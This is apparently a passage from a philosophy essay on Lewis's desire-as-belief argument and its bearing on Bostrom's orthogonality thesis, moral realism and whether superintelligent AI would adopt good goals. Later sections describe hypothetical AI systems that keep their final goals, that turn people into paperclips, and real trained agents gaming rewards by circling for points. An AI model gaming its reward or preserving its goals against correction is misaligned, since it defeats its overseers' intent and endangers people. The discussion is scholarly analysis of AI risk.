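The idea of a shifting content comes from Hájek and Pettit. On the thesis Lewis attacks, there is one proposition A° that every rational agent believes exactly as strongly as they desire A. Hájek and Pettit propose instead that for each agent at each time, there is some proposition that the agent believes as strongly as they desire A, and "A is good" expresses that proposition. "Good" then works rather like "I" or "now". When the colleague's remark raised the voter's credence in the old A° to 2/3, the desire to hire Meane stayed at 1/2. On the indexical thesis, "it would be good if Meane got the job" now expresses a different proposition, which the voter believes to degree 1/2.

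Lewis had dismissed this move as too easy, since it could let a proposition about a coin toss count as "A is good". Hájek and Pettit reply that "an easy victory is still a victory". They also point out that the move isn't always easy, because an agent with a limited range of credences may have a desire whose strength matches none of them. After the colleague's remark, the voter has credence 1/3 in each of three combinations, and no number of thirds adds up to 1/2, so no proposition has the right credence unless the voter also has opinions about other matters.

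Their main answer is that several familiar ethical theories already make the content shift, for independent reasons. According to the subjectivism that G. E. Moore described, a speaker who calls a thing good is reporting that they approve of it. Many consequentialists hold that the right act is the one with the highest expected goodness by the agent's own credences. On this view, a storm warning that changes a hiker's credences also changes the standard for the right path, because those credences are part of the standard.

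The indexical thesis makes disagreement hard to explain. If one voter calls Meane's appointment good and another denies it, each may be correctly reporting their own attitude. Hájek and Pettit answer that people who assume they have similar minds will take a difference in attitude as a sign that at least one of them has made a mistake, so they still have something to argue about. This seems right for hikers who differ because only one has heard the forecast. It is less convincing for "good", and it doesn't help someone who wants to say that their own past moral opinion was *false*. Bradley and Stefánsson add that the indexical thesis still has only two values, so the example of Ann and Bob refutes it as well.

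Campbell's claim that A° is a disguised conditional rests on a short derivation. Let H be the proposition that a good state of affairs obtains. H's being true is trivially good and its being false is trivially not good, so by the thesis H has desirability 1 and not-H has desirability 0. By the averaging rule, the desirability of a tautology is then P(H). After the agent learns A, A is as certain as a tautology and so has the same desirability, which is now P(H|A). By invariance, which Campbell accepts, A also had this desirability before the agent learned it. The thesis equates A's desirability with P(A°), so P(A°) = P(H|A).

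If that is right, Lewis was wrong to treat A and A° as separate propositions that can be true or false in any combination. The credence in A° is already a credence given A, so learning A can't change it, and independence always holds.

Campbell's equation needs a proposition whose credence equals P(H|A) for every rational agent, whatever the agent learns. But Lewis had argued, in his work on conditionals such as "if it rains, the match will be off", that no proposition's credence can always equal a conditional credence in this way, except in trivial cases. In *Probabilities of Conditionals II*, he agreed that the equality need hold only for credences a person could actually have, but argued that the problem remains because people should respond to new evidence by conditionalization.

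Campbell anticipates this reply, and notes that it would be a different argument from Lewis's and that the results about conditionals are controversial. The first point is fair, but it doesn't help the thesis, because if desire as belief needs an impossible proposition, Campbell has found a second refutation of it. The second point doesn't remove the impossibility, because the example of the skier who hears that there will be no hail produces it from only the thesis, the averaging rule and conditionalization, without the results about conditionals.

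Price (1989), in *Defending desire-as-belief*, avoids the problem by putting the condition into the thesis itself:

V(A) = P(A°|A)

Here A° can be an ordinary proposition with fixed content. In Lewis's example, both sides are 1/2 before and after the colleague speaks.

In Campbell's reconstruction, Lewis replied that this is really another thesis in disguise, which he called desire by necessity:

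V(A) = P(G|A)

G is the proposition that something objectively good happens, and it is the same for every rational agent. For a single complete world w, Price's equation gives V(w) = P(w°|w), where w° is the proposition that w is good. This probability is 1 or 0, because w° is either true or false in w. G is true in exactly the worlds where the probability is 1, so by the averaging rule V(A) = P(G|A) for every A. If everyone has the same halo function, everyone has the same G.

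Lewis did not try to refute desire by necessity. It is Broome's thesis with two degrees of goodness and an objective standard, and it is consistent with decision theory. Campbell suspects that Lewis was too firmly a Humean to think it had a real chance of being true. The thesis implies that two rational people with the same credences can never want different things. The anti-Humeans Lewis was arguing against claimed much less, only that a person's desires follow from that person's beliefs.

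Campbell thinks a weaker view is available, on which each rational agent has their own version of G. He takes Lewis's halo function to vary between agents too, but this is hard to reconcile with Lewis's definition, quoted by Hájek and Pettit, which has one function for all credences. And a Humean has no reason to deny the equation if each agent can have their own G, because it then means only that every agent has some aim and desires a proposition according to how likely that aim is to come about if the proposition is true.

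Even with a single G, the conflict with Humeanism is less direct than it looks. Bradley and Stefánsson point out that Michael Smith, who defends the Humean theory of motivation, allows that rationality may require certain desires to accompany certain beliefs. Smith could accept desire by necessity as a requirement on rational people and still hold that the desire is separate from the belief, and that the belief would not motivate anyone without it.

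## What the argument means for the orthogonality thesis

If desires are separate from beliefs, as Smith holds, a mind could know exactly what is good and not want it. In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) made a related claim about artificial intelligence. His orthogonality thesis holds that, in principle, an agent of almost any intelligence could have almost any final goal. A final goal is one an agent pursues for its own sake, and intelligence here means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. On this view, a system far cleverer than any human could have the sole aim of making as many paperclips as possible.

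The thesis is about which minds are possible, not which ones anyone will build. Bostrom allows a few exceptions, such as an intelligent mind with an urgent desire to be stupid, which might not stay intelligent for long. Arguments that advanced AI is dangerous often use the thesis as a premise. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) does so on the grounds that training a very capable system doesn't guarantee that it will care about human welfare or the objective moral good.

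An obvious objection to the orthogonality thesis is that enough intelligence would bring good goals with it, because more intelligent agents have more accurate beliefs, including about what is good, and those beliefs necessarily motivate whoever holds them. The blog post *Bostrom on Superintelligence and Orthogonality* (2012) calls this the motivating-belief objection. Bostrom answers that the Humean theory of motivation would block it, and in a footnote he lists Lewis's 1988 paper among recent defences of that theory.

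Lewis's paper gives orthogonality less support than the footnote suggests. Lewis attacked the view that an agent's desire for every proposition equals its credence that the proposition is good, but the objection to orthogonality requires only that an agent who becomes sure that welfare is good will want it more than paperclips. Lewis's proof also doesn't affect desire by necessity, the view most hostile to orthogonality. So the objection could hold even if the proof had no flaws.

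Bradley and List discuss neither AI nor orthogonality, so any connection between their reply and Bostrom's thesis is an inference. The reply removes one formal reason for thinking that beliefs about the good can't fix an agent's goals, but it doesn't establish the objection to orthogonality. It shows only that an agent can consistently want what it believes to be good, not that every intelligent agent must. Jeffrey's rules also allow an agent to be certain that only welfare is good and still want nothing but paperclips.

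### Two agents with the same knowledge

Agents who all want what they believe to be good may still want different things after learning the facts. In one version of Bradley and List's model, the desire-as-belief thesis covers only complete factual outcomes. Suppose there are just two such outcomes, one in which people flourish and one in which paperclips have replaced them. A "paperclip agent" has credence 0.95 that only the paperclip outcome is good and 0.05 that only the flourishing outcome is. A "welfare agent" has the reverse credences.

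Because their credences are decomposable, no factual discovery changes how either agent ranks the two outcomes, so both could learn all of physics, economics and human psychology and still want opposite things.

What the agents learn does change their plans. Suppose both think a new factory is equally likely to lead to either outcome, so each wants it to degree 0.5. They then learn that it would lead to the paperclip outcome with probability 0.9. By the averaging rule, the paperclip agent now wants the factory to degree 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.86, while the welfare agent wants it only to degree 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.95 = 0.14. The same information therefore gives the paperclip agent a reason to build the factory and the welfare agent a reason to stop it.

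So the condition that protects desire as belief from Lewis's proof also prevents factual knowledge from settling an agent's goals. But it doesn't prevent an agent from learning something purely evaluative. If the paperclip agent somehow learned that welfare is good, its goals would change at once. Some believers in objective moral truth think that we discover it by reasoning, as we discover mathematical truths, and a superintelligent system might be very good at that. We can't use the model to decide whether such discovery is possible, because it describes agents who have already drawn every logical consequence of their beliefs and so never learn anything just by thinking.

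### When facts bear on values

For an agent without decomposable credences, facts can change goals. Suppose an agent has credence 0.05 that welfare, not paperclips, is good. It then discovers that people from very different cultures come to value welfare after long reflection. It had expected to find this with probability 0.9 if welfare is good, and 0.1 if paperclips are. By conditionalization, its new credence that welfare is good is

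(0.05 × 0.9) / (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.1) = 0.045 / 0.14 ≈ 0.32.

If the agent satisfies Broome's thesis, its desire for welfare also rises from 0.05 to 0.32. The agent still prefers paperclips, but a second, independent finding of the same strength would raise that desire to 0.81 and reverse the preference.

Intelligence can improve an agent's goals through factual knowledge only if the agent sees correlations of this kind. These correlations aren't enough, because another agent might also start with a credence of 0.05 that welfare is good but have the two probabilities swapped, so that it treats the finding as evidence that paperclips are good. The same finding would lower its credence that welfare is good to about 0.006. An agent that starts with zero credence that welfare is good can't raise it by conditionalization. So different agents will end up with the same values only if they have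 suitable starting credences, and the rules of probability don't require such credences.

Experience tends to correct ordinary beliefs that start out wrong. A forecaster who thinks a red sky means snow will soon notice the mistake. It is less clear what could correct the agent with the swapped probabilities, because it can't check its moral predictions against observed goodness. The philosopher David Pearce has suggested that pain and pleasure reveal what is good and bad. *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood* (2025) explains that, if so, any advanced AI able to introspect on its own pain and pleasure would discover the moral truth. But the AI would have to feel pain, and it would also need a reason to care about the pain of others.

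It is also unclear whether an agent that changes its mind in this way has changed its *final* goal. In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021), the mathematician Olle Häggström recounts an exchange with the biologist Patrik Lindenfors, who asked why a superintelligent paperclip maximizer couldn't work out that preserving ecosystems is a better goal, and switch. Häggström replied that such a system would never have been a paperclip maximizer, because its real goal would have been to make paperclips until it found something worthier.

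By that standard, the agent that learns from other people's reflections always had the goal of bringing about whatever is good. The paperclip agent and the welfare agent also share this goal and differ only in their beliefs about what is good. That makes them weaker evidence for orthogonality in Bostrom's strict sense, though the paperclip agent would be no less dangerous to the people it wants to replace. The strict thesis depends on whether every sufficiently intelligent agent must want the good at all, which Bradley and List's model doesn't address.

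### Bostrom's other defences

Bostrom argues that orthogonality could be true even if Hume was wrong and some beliefs motivate by themselves, partly because an agent might have other desires strong enough to override that motivation. The blog post objects that moral beliefs, if they motivate at all, should motivate very strongly, because they are supposed to give us decisive reasons. But many people keep doing things they sincerely believe they ought to stop, so the objection needs a further argument that moral motivation must always win.

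Bostrom also suggests that an agent could be extremely intelligent without acquiring the motivating beliefs. According to the blog post, this is odd because planning well requires accurate beliefs about the world. To predict how people would resist being turned into paperclips, a machine would need to understand the moral views that guide them, but it wouldn't need to share those views. Similarly, a historian can predict when two gentlemen of 1800 would fight a duel without believing that honour requires it.

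A mind could also be so alien that it has nothing like human beliefs or desires. Bostrom says orthogonality would hold if someone could build such a system to pursue any given goal. The blog post objects that this merely restates the thesis, and that objection seems right.

The remaining defence separates intelligence from full rationality. Bostrom borrows the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pains except those that will fall on a Tuesday. The man would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache on Wednesday. Parfit thought this irrational, but Bostrom points out that such a man could still be excellent at planning. In the same way, a system might lack whatever faculty a fully rational agent uses to grasp moral facts, yet be very good at achieving its goals. The blog post calls this "a dubious definitional game". But the narrow definition of intelligence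 is useful in practice, because skill at planning is what would make a system with bad goals dangerous.

### The case from moral realism

Häggström set out a version of the opposing case in *Challenges to the Omohundro-Bostrom framework for AI motivations* (2019) and restated it in 2021. It combines three claims: there are objective moral truths, any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn them, and anyone who knows them must act on them. Häggström calls this combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order" and is sceptical of it, but thinks it would defeat orthogonality if true.

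If knowing a moral truth could motivate an AI, that would also undermine the usual reason for expecting it to keep its goals. A paperclip maximizer considering a switch to another goal will choose whichever option leads to more paperclips, which will nearly always be keeping its current goal. This reasoning assumes that only the system's existing goal can motivate it. If a moral truth could motivate it too, the number of paperclips would no longer settle the choice. Häggström admits that the reply to Lindenfors was therefore somewhat circular, because it assumed that stable final goals are possible.

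Others argue against the orthogonality thesis with more conviction. A forum essay, *If Moral Realism is true, then the Orthogonality Thesis is false*, argues that intelligence tends to produce true beliefs, including moral ones, and that believing something is wrong is a strong motive not to do it. It concludes that superintelligent agents are likely to be moral. *Against Coercion* (2026) goes further, arguing that if moral realism is true and a future AI is a genuine moral agent, it will adopt the objectively correct values even if its designers want it to have others.

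The step from moral belief to motivation depends on *motivational internalism*, which *Meta-ethics and AI* (2026) defines as the view that a sincere moral judgement necessarily brings at least some motivation to act on it. That view is weaker than Häggström's combination requires, because "some motivation" may not be enough to change what an agent does. The forum essay acknowledges that its argument fails if moral beliefs have no general connection with motivation.

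Dung (2024), in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, notes that these premises are fairly popular. In a 2020 survey of philosophers, about 65 per cent of specialists in metaethics accepted or leaned towards moral realism, and about 41 per cent internalism. But Dung thinks realists are more likely than others to reject internalism, so fewer may hold both views. Many internalists hold only that moral judgements motivate people who are psychologically normal or practically rational, and a superintelligent system might be neither.

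Dung's main reply is to grant the strongest form of internalism and argue that it still doesn't rule out a dangerous superintelligence. A professor of moral philosophy might write excellent papers on ethics and give good advice, but have no inclination to follow any of it. Internalists don't deny that such people could exist. They say that the professor isn't making genuine moral judgements, perhaps because someone with no motivation to act can't sincerely mean "I ought to". Likewise, if a superintelligent system says that killing is wrong and then turns everyone into paperclips, internalism implies only that it didn't sincerely judge killing to be wrong.

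A moral realist could answer that this system lacks some true beliefs, and so is less intelligent than it could be. But if the system can predict everything a sincere moral judge would say and do, it isn't clear that lacking those beliefs would make it worse at planning. Dung's reply therefore works against any attempt to derive good behaviour from the definition of a moral judgement. It doesn't rule out that, as an empirical matter, learning to reason well tends to make a mind care about morality.

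Even if Häggström's combination is true, humans might not be safe. Häggström cites a passage in which Bostrom considers whether the true morality might require us to maximize pleasure. A superintelligent system that acted on this might turn all available matter, including us, into whatever arrangement produces the most pleasure per kilogram.

### How minds get their goals

Some critics of the orthogonality thesis argue from how minds develop. Dung discusses the philosopher Peter Railton's suggestion that sensitivity to moral features of a situation and sensitivity to evidence may develop together, which would make it hard to remove one without damaging the other. Railton's evidence includes the cognitive deficits of psychopaths. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that evolved intelligence can't be separated from values, because what an organism learns depends on what it needs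 to survive and flourish. On this view, the paperclip scenario is highly unrealistic.

These arguments may show that intelligent minds always have some values, but Bostrom's thesis already assumes that they have goals. If what an organism values depends on what it needs, then organisms with different needs should value different things, which fits orthogonality quite well. Railton's suggestion is more of a threat, since it gives a reason to expect moral sensitivity in particular. But it concerns what usually happens, and Dung points out that even if it is right, some superintelligent systems could lack good goals.

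In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Stuart Armstrong tries to show how much someone must claim to deny that such systems are possible. They would have to say that there is some goal no efficient algorithm could pursue, and that a human society determined to build such an algorithm would fail even with vast resources and a million years. Armstrong thinks this is extremely implausible. But a believer in Häggström's combination could accept both claims and say that any algorithm clever enough would abandon the goal its builders had given it.

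Dung offers more direct evidence from reinforcement learning, in which developers train a system to increase a numerical reward. Within limits, they can choose almost any reward and train the system to become very good at obtaining it. Systems trained to play video games, for example, sometimes collect points by moving in circles forever, and greater skill doesn't lead them to pursue something more sensible. But Dung leaves open whether such a wide range of rewards could be used to train a system that can solve the full variety of real-world problems. If only some rewards can produce abilities that broad, a superintelligent system might also be able to have only some goals.
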